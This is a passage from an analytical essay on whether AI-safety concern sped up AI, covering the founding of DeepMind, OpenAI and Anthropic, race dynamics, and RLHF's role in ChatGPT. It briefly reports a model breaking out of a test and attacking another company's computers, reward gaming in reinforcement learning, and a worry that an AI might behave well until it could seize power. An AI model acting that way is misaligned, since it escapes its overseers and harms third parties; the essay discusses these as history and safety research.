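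A company's decision to enter the field is close to the opposite of the gradual policymaking Hirschman had in mind, though the company can learn from the many smaller decisions it makes later, such as what to publish and when to release a model. One of his reasons for doubting that such a company has backfired is therefore weak, but this doesn't show that any of them has.

### Whether a familiar argument is a suspect one

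Hirschman accepted that an argument is not wrong just because people use it repeatedly, as Driver points out, but thought that his examples should make readers suspicious. That seems reasonable, since a critic's warning that a reform will backfire tells us very little if the critic says the same of every reform. But any evidence the critic offers deserves the same attention as anyone else's.

Driver's examples show how widely people use the argument. In 1964 Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale, warned that banning racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants could make relations between the races worse. He later renounced his opposition to the ban at a Senate confirmation hearing. Driver also found the same form of argument among liberal law professors, who often warn that court rulings in favour of minorities provoke a backlash. One of them, Sunstein, had written that judges' involvement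 "may well undermine the very causes that it purports to help".

Sunstein therefore had some experience of the argument when he criticised it in 2022. He thinks predictions that a reform will backfire are often wishful thinking, and that the remedy is to test them. He accepts that some nudges do backfire. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes have argued that automatically enrolling American workers in pension plans can reduce total savings. More people join, but many stay at the low default contribution, often 3% of pay, when they would otherwise have chosen to save more.

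Sunstein disputed Chater and Loewenstein's broader claim that nudges draw support away from larger reforms. He replied that a nudge might also have no effect on those reforms, or might prepare the way for them. To find out, one would have to run history twice, once with the nudge and once without. Many of the people who worked to pass the major US climate law of 2022 had also strongly favoured climate nudges.

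Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, found it strange to be called reactionary for wanting more ambitious reforms. They said their doubts about whether nudges work came from statistical reviews of many trials. They also argued that it is not reactionary to point out that a policy backfires if it really does, and that keeping quiet about it would be "wishful thinking". For the claim that nudges crowd out larger reforms, they cited studies including a survey experiment on support for a carbon tax that Loewenstein had co-written. Sunstein had already objected that survey answers can't show that any country rejected a carbon tax because a nudge was available. Chater and Loewenstein replied that he often relies on surveys himself.

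Chater and Loewenstein are right that whether a critic counts as reactionary has no bearing on whether nudges delay larger reforms. But Sunstein is right that although a survey can show that a mechanism is possible, it takes much more evidence to show that it has changed what governments do. Many arguments about AI have the same gap, because it is easy to describe how a warning or a discovery could have sped up AI development and hard to show that it did.

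### Five questions for a backfire claim

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any claim that an action made things worse.

1. *What outcome got worse, and compared with what?* Murray and his critics could look at the same family and disagree about whether welfare had failed, because he was measuring independence and they were measuring income. The makers of *Scared Straight* named an outcome but had no baseline.
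2. *Has anyone observed the mechanism at work?* Malthus deduced his from assumptions about hunger and sex. A good randomised trial can reveal harm even when nobody understands the cause, but without one, the mechanism is often the best evidence that the action caused the change.
3. *Has the claimant counted the benefits?* The commissioners of 1834 collected stories about idleness. They did not set against these the families who got through a winter without work because the parish fed them.
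4. *What finding would show that the claim is wrong?* Wood and Porter could test the backfire effect because it predicted something specific about what people would believe after reading a correction. If rising poverty and falling poverty would both confirm a theory, neither is evidence for it.
5. *Has the claimant changed the claim when evidence came in?* Nyhan narrowed his to fit the new results. It is a bad sign if the claimant instead switches to a different outcome each time the old one fails to get worse.

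A claim that lacks good answers to these questions may still be true. Before the first trial in 1967, nobody could have answered most of them well about prison visits, but the visits may already have been doing harm.

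## The argument that safety fears created the leading AI companies

To turn the early history of the three leading AI companies into a perversity argument, a critic needs four premises:

1. Worry about AI supplied founders, money or staff to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. These companies made AI advance faster.
3. Without that worry, similar companies would have come later, or not at all.
4. The speed-up did more harm than the companies' safety work did good.

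A critic who takes the aim to have been delay, and not lower risk, can stop after the third.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the accusation most fully, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who say it might kill everyone, and that without them there would probably be no race. Some critics inside the safety community are almost as harsh about Anthropic's founders, calling them "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who pushed AI forward and gave safety as their reason.

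Two books by journalists support parts of the charge: Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which is about DeepMind. Mallaby writes that when safety-minded researchers at OpenAI pushed to build much larger language models, they fired "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Ngo quotes this in *What just happened?* but thinks it is only partly true. Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers Mallaby names, told Ngo he had not supported the push.

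### How DeepMind found its first investors

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He had been in contact with Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle for years and contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001.

Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind find money. In 2006 he had started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and danger of AGI, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. According to Salon, Hassabis then went to Thiel's house and asked him to back DeepMind, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with connecting the company to Thiel.

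The man who introduced Hassabis to Thiel was worried about AI, but that probably wasn't why Thiel invested. Hassabis seems to have won him over by talking about chess rather than danger. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on the New York Times, he described how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel was also publicly complaining in those years that technology was stagnating, which is a reason to fund an ambitious AI company and is unrelated to fear of AI.

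Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer case of a worried investor, because Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him that AGI could threaten human survival. But people often exaggerate his role in funding DeepMind. In a forum exchange titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn replied that he had not invested in the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

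The dates also matter because Yudkowsky's aims changed. He began as an enthusiast who wanted to bring on "the singularity", the point at which AI starts to redesign itself, and he offered his 2001 mailing list as a place to discuss strategies for accelerating it. If the list encouraged Legg to pursue AGI, Yudkowsky got roughly what he wanted at the time, so the effect was not perverse. The 2010 introduction is a better example of perversity, because by then he was warning people about AI.

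### OpenAI's founding emails

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its mission as a nonprofit. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with others that OpenAI published.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that since it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

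Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind comes up repeatedly in the emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because he thought its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one. They also thought the control he was demanding over OpenAI would let Musk create one himself.

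The founders therefore had two fears, that nobody would be able to control advanced AI and that the wrong person would. Both are worries about AI, so the first premise holds for OpenAI. But the second fear provided much of the motivation for founding it. That fear is also a more direct reason to build AI yourself, since a person who fears only that AI will be uncontrollable gains little by building it first.

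The mission also helped to attract staff. OpenAI paid its founding researchers $275,000 a year plus a small stake in start-ups backed by Altman's investment programme, when one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", but he also wrote that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay.

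The case went to trial in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all" and traced the story of OpenAI to an insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who had called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence the parties submitted before the trial showed Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would.

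Musk had an obvious reason to stress the founders' good intentions, since his case was that OpenAI had betrayed them. He also owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was suing to help it. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. OpenAI says he left when he could not get majority ownership and full control.

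In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict doesn't help explain why the founders acted. Their 2015 emails are better evidence than anything they said in court eleven years later, because they wrote the emails before they fell out, when none of them was trying to win a lawsuit.

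### What Altman's post is worth

Altman wrote in a February 2023 post that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. In the text that Smoking Robot reproduces, Altman said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman had a stake in claiming that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AI. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity. Replying that Yudkowsky started it himself is a good retort, and it also makes Altman look less responsible. Altman even joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The "more than anyone else" deserves little weight, because Altman was running the company that had released ChatGPT nine weeks before and was himself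 a strong candidate.

Altman's specific claims are better evidence. Hagey's account supports the claim about DeepMind, although Altman did not work there and must have known of it second-hand. He is one of the few people who would know why OpenAI was started. In his May 2015 email he gave a different reason, which was that he didn't want Google to develop AI first, but both reasons could be true if Yudkowsky's arguments were part of why Altman cared who was first. Altman had written on his blog that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

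Altman's post is fair evidence that worry about AI helped to create OpenAI, but poor evidence that AI came sooner as a result, because Altman did not say what would have happened without Yudkowsky. In 2015 he thought that somebody would build AI anyway.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Hao reports that several of them, including Amodei, complained about Altman to members of OpenAI's board before they left. They said he had let people who disagreed with him believe they had a say over a deal with Microsoft and the release of the language model GPT-3, when he had already decided. Hao accepts that the split was over safety, as the founders say, but thinks it was also about power, because Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values.

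They left in a hurry. One of them told Hao that training the best models would keep getting more expensive, so anyone who wanted to start a company was "on a clock". The hurry only makes sense if the group already meant to train such models itself, because researchers who wanted to study other people's models could have taken their time.

Anthropic is the strongest case for the first premise. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and put in $25 million himself, according to Salon. Many of the early staff were effective altruists, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had come to see AI as one of the greatest dangers. Other investors later put in much more, including $4 billion from Amazon by 2024, but they could do so only because the company already existed.

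### Whether the companies sped AI up

In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent in its circle, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AGI, and that openness helped with recruitment for the time being.

Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had helped start OpenAI and by then worked for Musk at Tesla, made the point more sharply in an email that is also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. OpenAI could not match Google's spending, and he wrote that if it kept publishing its research without being able to compete, "you might in fact be making things worse", because Google could immediately copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. DeepMind had already used one of OpenAI's algorithms to produce a widely seen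 result in which simulated bodies learned parkour, and Sutskever had reported this to Musk as good news in July 2017.

Unlike Malthus's perversity argument, this one has a mechanism that people had observed. But the effect was probably small at that stage. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 of the specialised chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. The researchers OpenAI hired from Google and Facebook would otherwise have continued doing AI research there. In December 2018 Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0%, according to The Tech Emails Files, and lamented that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

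He was wrong about that, because OpenAI had more effect once it began to train much larger language models, and above all when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo calls that launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, and that seems right. OpenAI had aimed to lead from early on. Sutskever's list of what it would take "to be in the business of building safe AGI" began with having the best results in the field every year.

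OpenAI also tried to hold others back. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told the board that a step the company was considering would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. If this had worked, it would have offset part of the speed-up. But ChatGPT came out two months later and had the opposite effect on rivals and investors.

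Anthropic's record is more mixed. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said it generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable. Ngo, who is otherwise harshly critical of Anthropic, credits it for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. This restraint probably delayed the rush into AI by some months, though the delay could not have been more than about eight months, because ChatGPT then set off the rush.

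Anthropic's restraint did not last. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views* appeared, TechCrunch reported on a document in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and would need to spend a billion dollars over 18 months. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht called Anthropic the leading AI developer. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue that it adds little to the pace of AI development because it stays a step behind its competitors.

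### "Someone else would have built it"

People accused of speeding up AI often reply that if they had not built it, someone else would have. Altman had already made this argument in his email of May 2015. It is a version of Hirschman's futility thesis, used here to argue that they did no harm because staying out would have changed nothing.

People who use this defence tend to overlook that the same baseline applies to the good a company does. If an identical company would have appeared at the same moment, the real one deserves no credit for its safety research either. A commenter on Ngo's essay said that people usually count the good they did as their own and treat the harm as inevitable, and called this "a kind of accounting fraud".

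A more careful version of the argument avoids the fraud. The company can say that another company in its place would have moved just as fast but more recklessly, and claim credit only for the difference. Any firm selling a chatbot to the public would have trained it not to insult customers, so Anthropic can't take credit for that. It might take credit for its early work on seeing what happens inside a model, if a purely commercial firm would not have done it.

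Google continued developing AI after OpenAI was founded, but even this version of the argument assumes that one company replaced the other. Founding OpenAI made the world safer only if OpenAI made Google more careful, beat it, or made safety discoveries that Google would use, and only if these benefits outweighed the harm of giving Google a competitor.

Whether and when someone else would have built the same thing is a question of fact, and Hao thinks no one else would have. She argues that OpenAI presented its path as inevitable when it was "the opposite of inevitable", and that very expensive language models could have come only from a place with OpenAI's billionaires, its ideology and Altman's gift for raising money. Her best evidence is how other companies behaved. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But when Jeff Dean, Google's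 head of research, proposed pooling the company's computers to train one giant model, its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team a billion dollars for something so vague.

Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that Hao doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which makes computing steadily cheaper. So a project that only OpenAI's backers would pay for in one year is one that many others can afford some years later.

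A hypothetical example shows how much OpenAI's lead could depend on how fast computing costs fall. Suppose that training a certain model costs $800 million, and that nobody without OpenAI's unusual backing would spend more than $100 million on it. The cost would have to halve three times before anyone else tried, which would take six years if it halved every two years. But computing for AI has often improved faster than that, and Sutskever predicted in 2017 that the hardware would speed up tenfold every year for the next four or five years. If costs fell at that rate, the others would be only eleven months behind.

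Ngo is therefore right that cheaper computing makes "only OpenAI" hard to believe. But Hao's third premise makes only the weaker claim that similar companies would have come later. Her evidence about Google and China supports this, since both had the talent and neither was in a hurry, but it does not show how much later. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers at Google and Facebook were asking for the money to build large models, and one of them would probably have got it eventually.

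### Three groups that could each have stayed out

Ngo also weakens the defence by observing that when people at OpenAI told themselves someone else would do it, the most likely "someone else" was often another group that said it was worried about AI. Each group could point to the others and be partly right. Geoffrey Irving, for example, a safety researcher at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in 2019. Mallaby describes him telling his new colleagues that they needed to do better on language models.

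In a hypothetical case, three groups worried about AI are all building it. If one stays out, AI arrives one month later. If two stay out, it arrives three months later, and if all three stay out, it arrives 24 months later, because nobody else is close. Each group's safety research is worth as much as three extra months of preparation, and that research is lost if the group stays out.

| Groups that stay out | Delay gained | Safety research lost | Net effect on preparation |
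|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 month | 3 months' worth | 2 months worse |
| Two | 3 months | 6 months' worth | 3 months worse |
| All three | 24 months | 9 months' worth | 15 months better |

Each group is right to build, taking the other two as given. By joining in, it speeds up AI by one month and adds three months' worth of safety research, so the acceleration offsets only part of the benefit. But together the three groups have sped up AI by 24 months and added nine months' worth of research, so their joint effect is perverse even though each group judged its own effect correctly.

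A founder who says "we made a month's difference" and a critic who says the safety community brought AI forward by two years can therefore both be right about the facts. The critic goes wrong only in blaming each group for the full 24 months, which adds up to 72 months when AI arrived only 24 months sooner.

Which row applies depends on who is deciding and what they can influence. When Tallinn considered funding Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI and DeepMind were already at work and he could not close them, so the first row applied. The last row applies when judging the safety community as a whole. Ngo wants individuals to give the last row more weight too. He suggests that people act as though they were also choosing for many others, partly because others will copy them and partly because people with similar beliefs tend to reach similar decisions. For example, if three groups have read the same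 essays and each goes ahead because it expects the other two to, together they make their predictions come true.

The real companies made their decisions at different times, unlike the groups in the example. OpenAI's founders started it largely because they feared DeepMind, and Anthropic came out of a quarrel inside OpenAI. If DeepMind had never existed, the other two might not have either, so the earliest decision may have made much more than one month's difference. By the same reasoning, the decision to start Anthropic may have mattered less, because a race was already under way. But Ngo points out that Amodei had helped start that race while he was at OpenAI, and so helped create the problem he now offers to solve.

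The figure of 24 months also assumes that no fourth group is close behind. If Meta or a Chinese company would have reached the same point three months later, the three groups would have gained three months by all staying out and lost nine months' worth of research. Building would then have been the right choice for each group and for the three together. The dispute between Hao and Ngo therefore depends on how far behind the nearest company with no roots in AI safety was. Hao's reporting suggests that before ChatGPT it was years behind in commitment, though not in talent.

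Staying out is also hard to sustain. In a reply to Ngo, a member of a Prague research group recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. It published none of them and kept working on theory. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Groups that hold back like this leave little record, which may make the safety community look more uniformly eager to build than it was.

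### The race to the top

The fourth premise is about what the companies did for safety. Anthropic's main defence is that it has started a "race to the top". It argues that if one leading company adopts strict safety practices and still does well, customers, employees and governments will expect the same of the others. Amodei told Time magazine that he wanted to pull the industry in a direction "where everyone can be the good guy", not to cast Anthropic as the good guys and its rivals as the bad guys.

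This is a better argument than "someone else would have built it". It doesn't require Anthropic to replace a worse company, because the benefit comes from changing how other companies behave. But Anthropic does have to stay near the front, since other companies are unlikely to imitate an unimportant one. The speed-up is then a harm accepted in exchange for influence, and the question is what that influence has achieved.

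Anthropic's attempt to start a "race to the top" on safety has had some effect. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within the next year. Not all of this is due to Anthropic, because both companies had founders who worried about AI and might have written such policies anyway. Musk's xAI, which had more to change, moved much less. And in 2026 Anthropic retreated from part of its own commitment. Anthropic can lead competitors to raise their safety standards, but pressure from them can also lead it to lower its own. Its supporters need to show that the first effect has been larger.

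The founders' early forecasts of their progress on safety were too optimistic. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In the same email, he promised that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a last-minute race, and set out plans for an enormous data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. OpenAI has not solved safety. It did grow, though not on that timetable.

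Leicht observes that in 2026 the worst risks seemed to come from the most safety-conscious companies. An OpenAI model had broken out of a test and attacked another company's computers, and Anthropic's best models could damage critical infrastructure. Leicht calls this a temporary effect of who is ahead, although it looks like strong support for the fourth premise. The careful companies have the most powerful models, so they encounter the dangers first, and less careful companies will have equally powerful models before long. A fair comparison would require seeing what the less careful companies do once they have those models.

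Nobody has produced an estimate of the overall effect of AI safety efforts that should persuade someone on the other side. Ngo, who has documented the speed-up in more detail than most, says he is not confident that it has been bad for the world. Torres is confident that it has, and concludes that governments should stop listening to the people who helped to cause the race. Tallinn's investments are a reason to be wary of his advice about which AI companies to support, but they have no bearing on whether he is right that AGI is dangerous. People who distrust those who helped to cause the race still need to know about the dangers.

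## The argument that alignment research made AI more capable and easier to sell

Much of what the three companies sell depends on techniques that their safety researchers developed and called alignment research. Critics say these techniques removed an obstacle that had kept language models from becoming popular products, which attracted the money that paid for more capable models. If the critics are right, people trying to make AI safe reduced the time they had to do so.

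Richard Ngo's August 2026 essay *What just happened?* gives the fullest version of this argument. He argues that people who called themselves alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped build large language models and then trained them to be good assistants. He thinks the label "alignment research" lost most of its meaning in the process. Ngo worked at two of the companies and knows many of the people, but he reports some events only as his "understanding" of what happened.

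Most of the dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. This works well in a video game, which already keeps score. But nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and with a crude formula the robot may learn to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. Many safety researchers fear a more dangerous version of the same failure in advanced AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cited this fear as a reason for the work.

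They replaced the formula with human judgement:

1. The program tries things out in a game or a simulated world.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The first program trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and people then compare clips of its new behaviour.

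If two clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

The reward model makes the method practical because it can score thousands of hours of practice that no person has time to watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that would have been hard to define with a formula.

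Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had been training programs on human ratings and comparisons for years. Their contribution was to make this work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. They included Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown. Amodei and Brown later helped found Anthropic.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

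Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, wanted to use RLHF on language models next. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), his defence of the research, describes what followed. A 2017 prototype was too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to deploy it.

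*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was made from GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. To help close this gap, 40 contractors first wrote good answers to users' requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning. The contractors then ranked answers that the model had written, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model was trained to earn high scores from the reward model.

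WebGPT, another OpenAI project, let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman, who led it, mainly worked on reinforcement learning but had also co-written a well-known paper on AI safety. Ngo remembers him arguing in 2021 that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who was at OpenAI but did not work on WebGPT, recalls telling everyone involved that this argument was obviously not a good reason to work on it.

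ChatGPT took ideas from InstructGPT and, as far as Ngo knows, much of its code from WebGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already answered questions and used RLHF, but its browsing was unreliable, so ChatGPT left browsing out.

### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

People can't give useful feedback on a conversation that a model is too weak to hold. Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, gave this as a reason to build GPT-2 and then GPT-3. *What just happened?* quotes a 2019 interview from Karen Hao's book in which he told her that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving, who supported the plan, later recalled that his group had struggled to make language models obey instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger".

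Hao reports that Amodei also wanted OpenAI to extend its lead by building a much larger model as fast as possible and not releasing it immediately. Ngo believes that Amodei was thinking of a lead over China as well. Amodei trained GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot.

The argument for building a stronger model made sense in 2019, when models could barely follow a conversation. But researchers can always learn something from a more capable model that they couldn't learn from a weaker one, so the same argument would have supported building each successive model, with no point at which to stop. Ngo observes that someone with enough foresight who cared only about capability would have done much the same engineering.

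Safety researchers were also divided, and Christiano did not support the plan. In a 2023 comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models, not that they had worked on RLHF. That seems right, since RLHF without a large language model had produced backflips and better play in old video games.

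### DeepMind and Anthropic

Before Irving arrived in 2019, DeepMind paid little attention to language models. Its most senior researchers had strong views about which ideas would lead to AGI, and the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed an AI would need a body, at least a simulated one. One team was building a huge virtual world in which programs would hunt and eat each other, as animals did during evolution.

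When Irving moved to DeepMind, he brought a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that text contains much of what people have learned from living in the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the chatbot as alignment research, but according to *What just happened?* Sparrow was also important for Gemini, the model Google now sells.

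Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than programs that learn everything by reinforcement learning, so speeding up their development would reduce risk. Ngo doubts that they meant it, because anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF. This is weak evidence of bad faith, because a person can reasonably think it safer to use reinforcement learning to adjust a model that has learned from human writing than to train an agent from scratch with it.

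In its first paper, "A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment", Anthropic aimed to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which it called tackling alignment "directly". Ngo finds that absurd, because no such assistant existed yet. In his view, Anthropic was inventing a product to have something to align. Anthropic went on to train an assistant with RLHF, and later replaced many of the human ratings with AI ratings.

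By 2022, all three companies had developed something like ChatGPT, and people concerned about AI safety had done much of the work at each one. This is the best-documented part of Ngo's case. Even his critics in the essay's comments mostly accept it, and argue about what followed.

### How much RLHF improved GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training, and had raters compare the answers. The raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of instructions being followed.

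InstructGPT also made up information less often. On tasks that required it to use only the text it had received, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. At first it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax", but they recovered most of the loss by adjusting the training. RLHF made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use and initially weakened some of them slightly, so for this stage of the work, "easier to sell" is a fairer charge than "more capable".

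Ngo uses the result for the small model against Christiano, who had said that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF. When quoting it, Ngo mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. It was the original GPT-3, without any fine-tuning, so the result combines the benefit of imitating good answers with the benefit of RLHF. The same paper contains a better comparison for his purpose. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a model with supervised fine-tuning alone about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if RLHF had added nothing. This is a clear advantage, but much less dramatic than beating a model more than 100 times as large.

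Ngo reports another objection in a footnote, from the safety researcher Beth Barnes. InstructGPT had been trained to please raters, so it is not surprising that raters liked it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly anticipated this by also testing the models on contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The model had therefore not merely learned the quirks of particular people, although paid contractors may still differ from the public. Ngo later accepted in a comment that the objection could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

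### Christiano's defence

Christiano did not think RLHF would solve alignment. People can't always tell whether an AI has done well, and a sufficiently clever system might behave well only until it could seize power. He was more interested in methods for dealing with those problems, such as having two AI systems debate so that a human judge can spot mistakes. But these methods also depend on learning from costly human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He worked on RLHF to show that it could be done, and to get people interested in what would still go wrong.

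*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* lists several benefits of RLHF research. Researchers can study the failures of a real system instead of arguing about an imaginary one. They learn how to turn an idea into working software. They can also persuade other people to take an advanced problem seriously, which is difficult while the simple solution is untried and models still have plenty of ordinary faults.

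He thought the downside was small compared with these benefits. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" because other methods could fix many of the same faults. Other people would also have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning unused potential that could allow a sudden jump in capability later. People would underestimate AI for longer, then rush to catch up when the systems were closer to being dangerous.

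He later made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten, and thought his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020. The last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

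Part of the defence is that Christiano built RLHF as a step towards better methods, but Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither got far. Christiano conceded in 2023 that he had expected methods such as debate to start working on much smaller models than they did, and had been wrong by a factor of about 100. He considered this the strongest argument that his early work had achieved little, because researchers could have studied other problems until someone else developed RLHF.

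The work did teach people something about safety. A later RLHF project on summarizing text measured how hard one can train a model against a reward model before its real performance gets worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rarely likes the AI companies' research, praised the researchers for expecting this failure and measuring it. After a commenter told him about the praise, Ngo said it moved him towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

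### ChatGPT without RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano a few weeks after ChatGPT became a sensation. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also pointed out that no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half before ChatGPT. Only Anthropic had one, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

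In the exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was a conversational assistant for ordinary users, it was easy to access, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training it on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would in any case have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

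Habryka doubted that examples would have been enough. He expected good ones to be hard to produce, and thought a chatbot trained on them would be harder to control, especially when users tried to make it say something scandalous. That had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots.

They disagreed less about the size of the effect than they first thought:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
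| ChatGPT without RLHF | Almost as influential | Much harder to control and sell |
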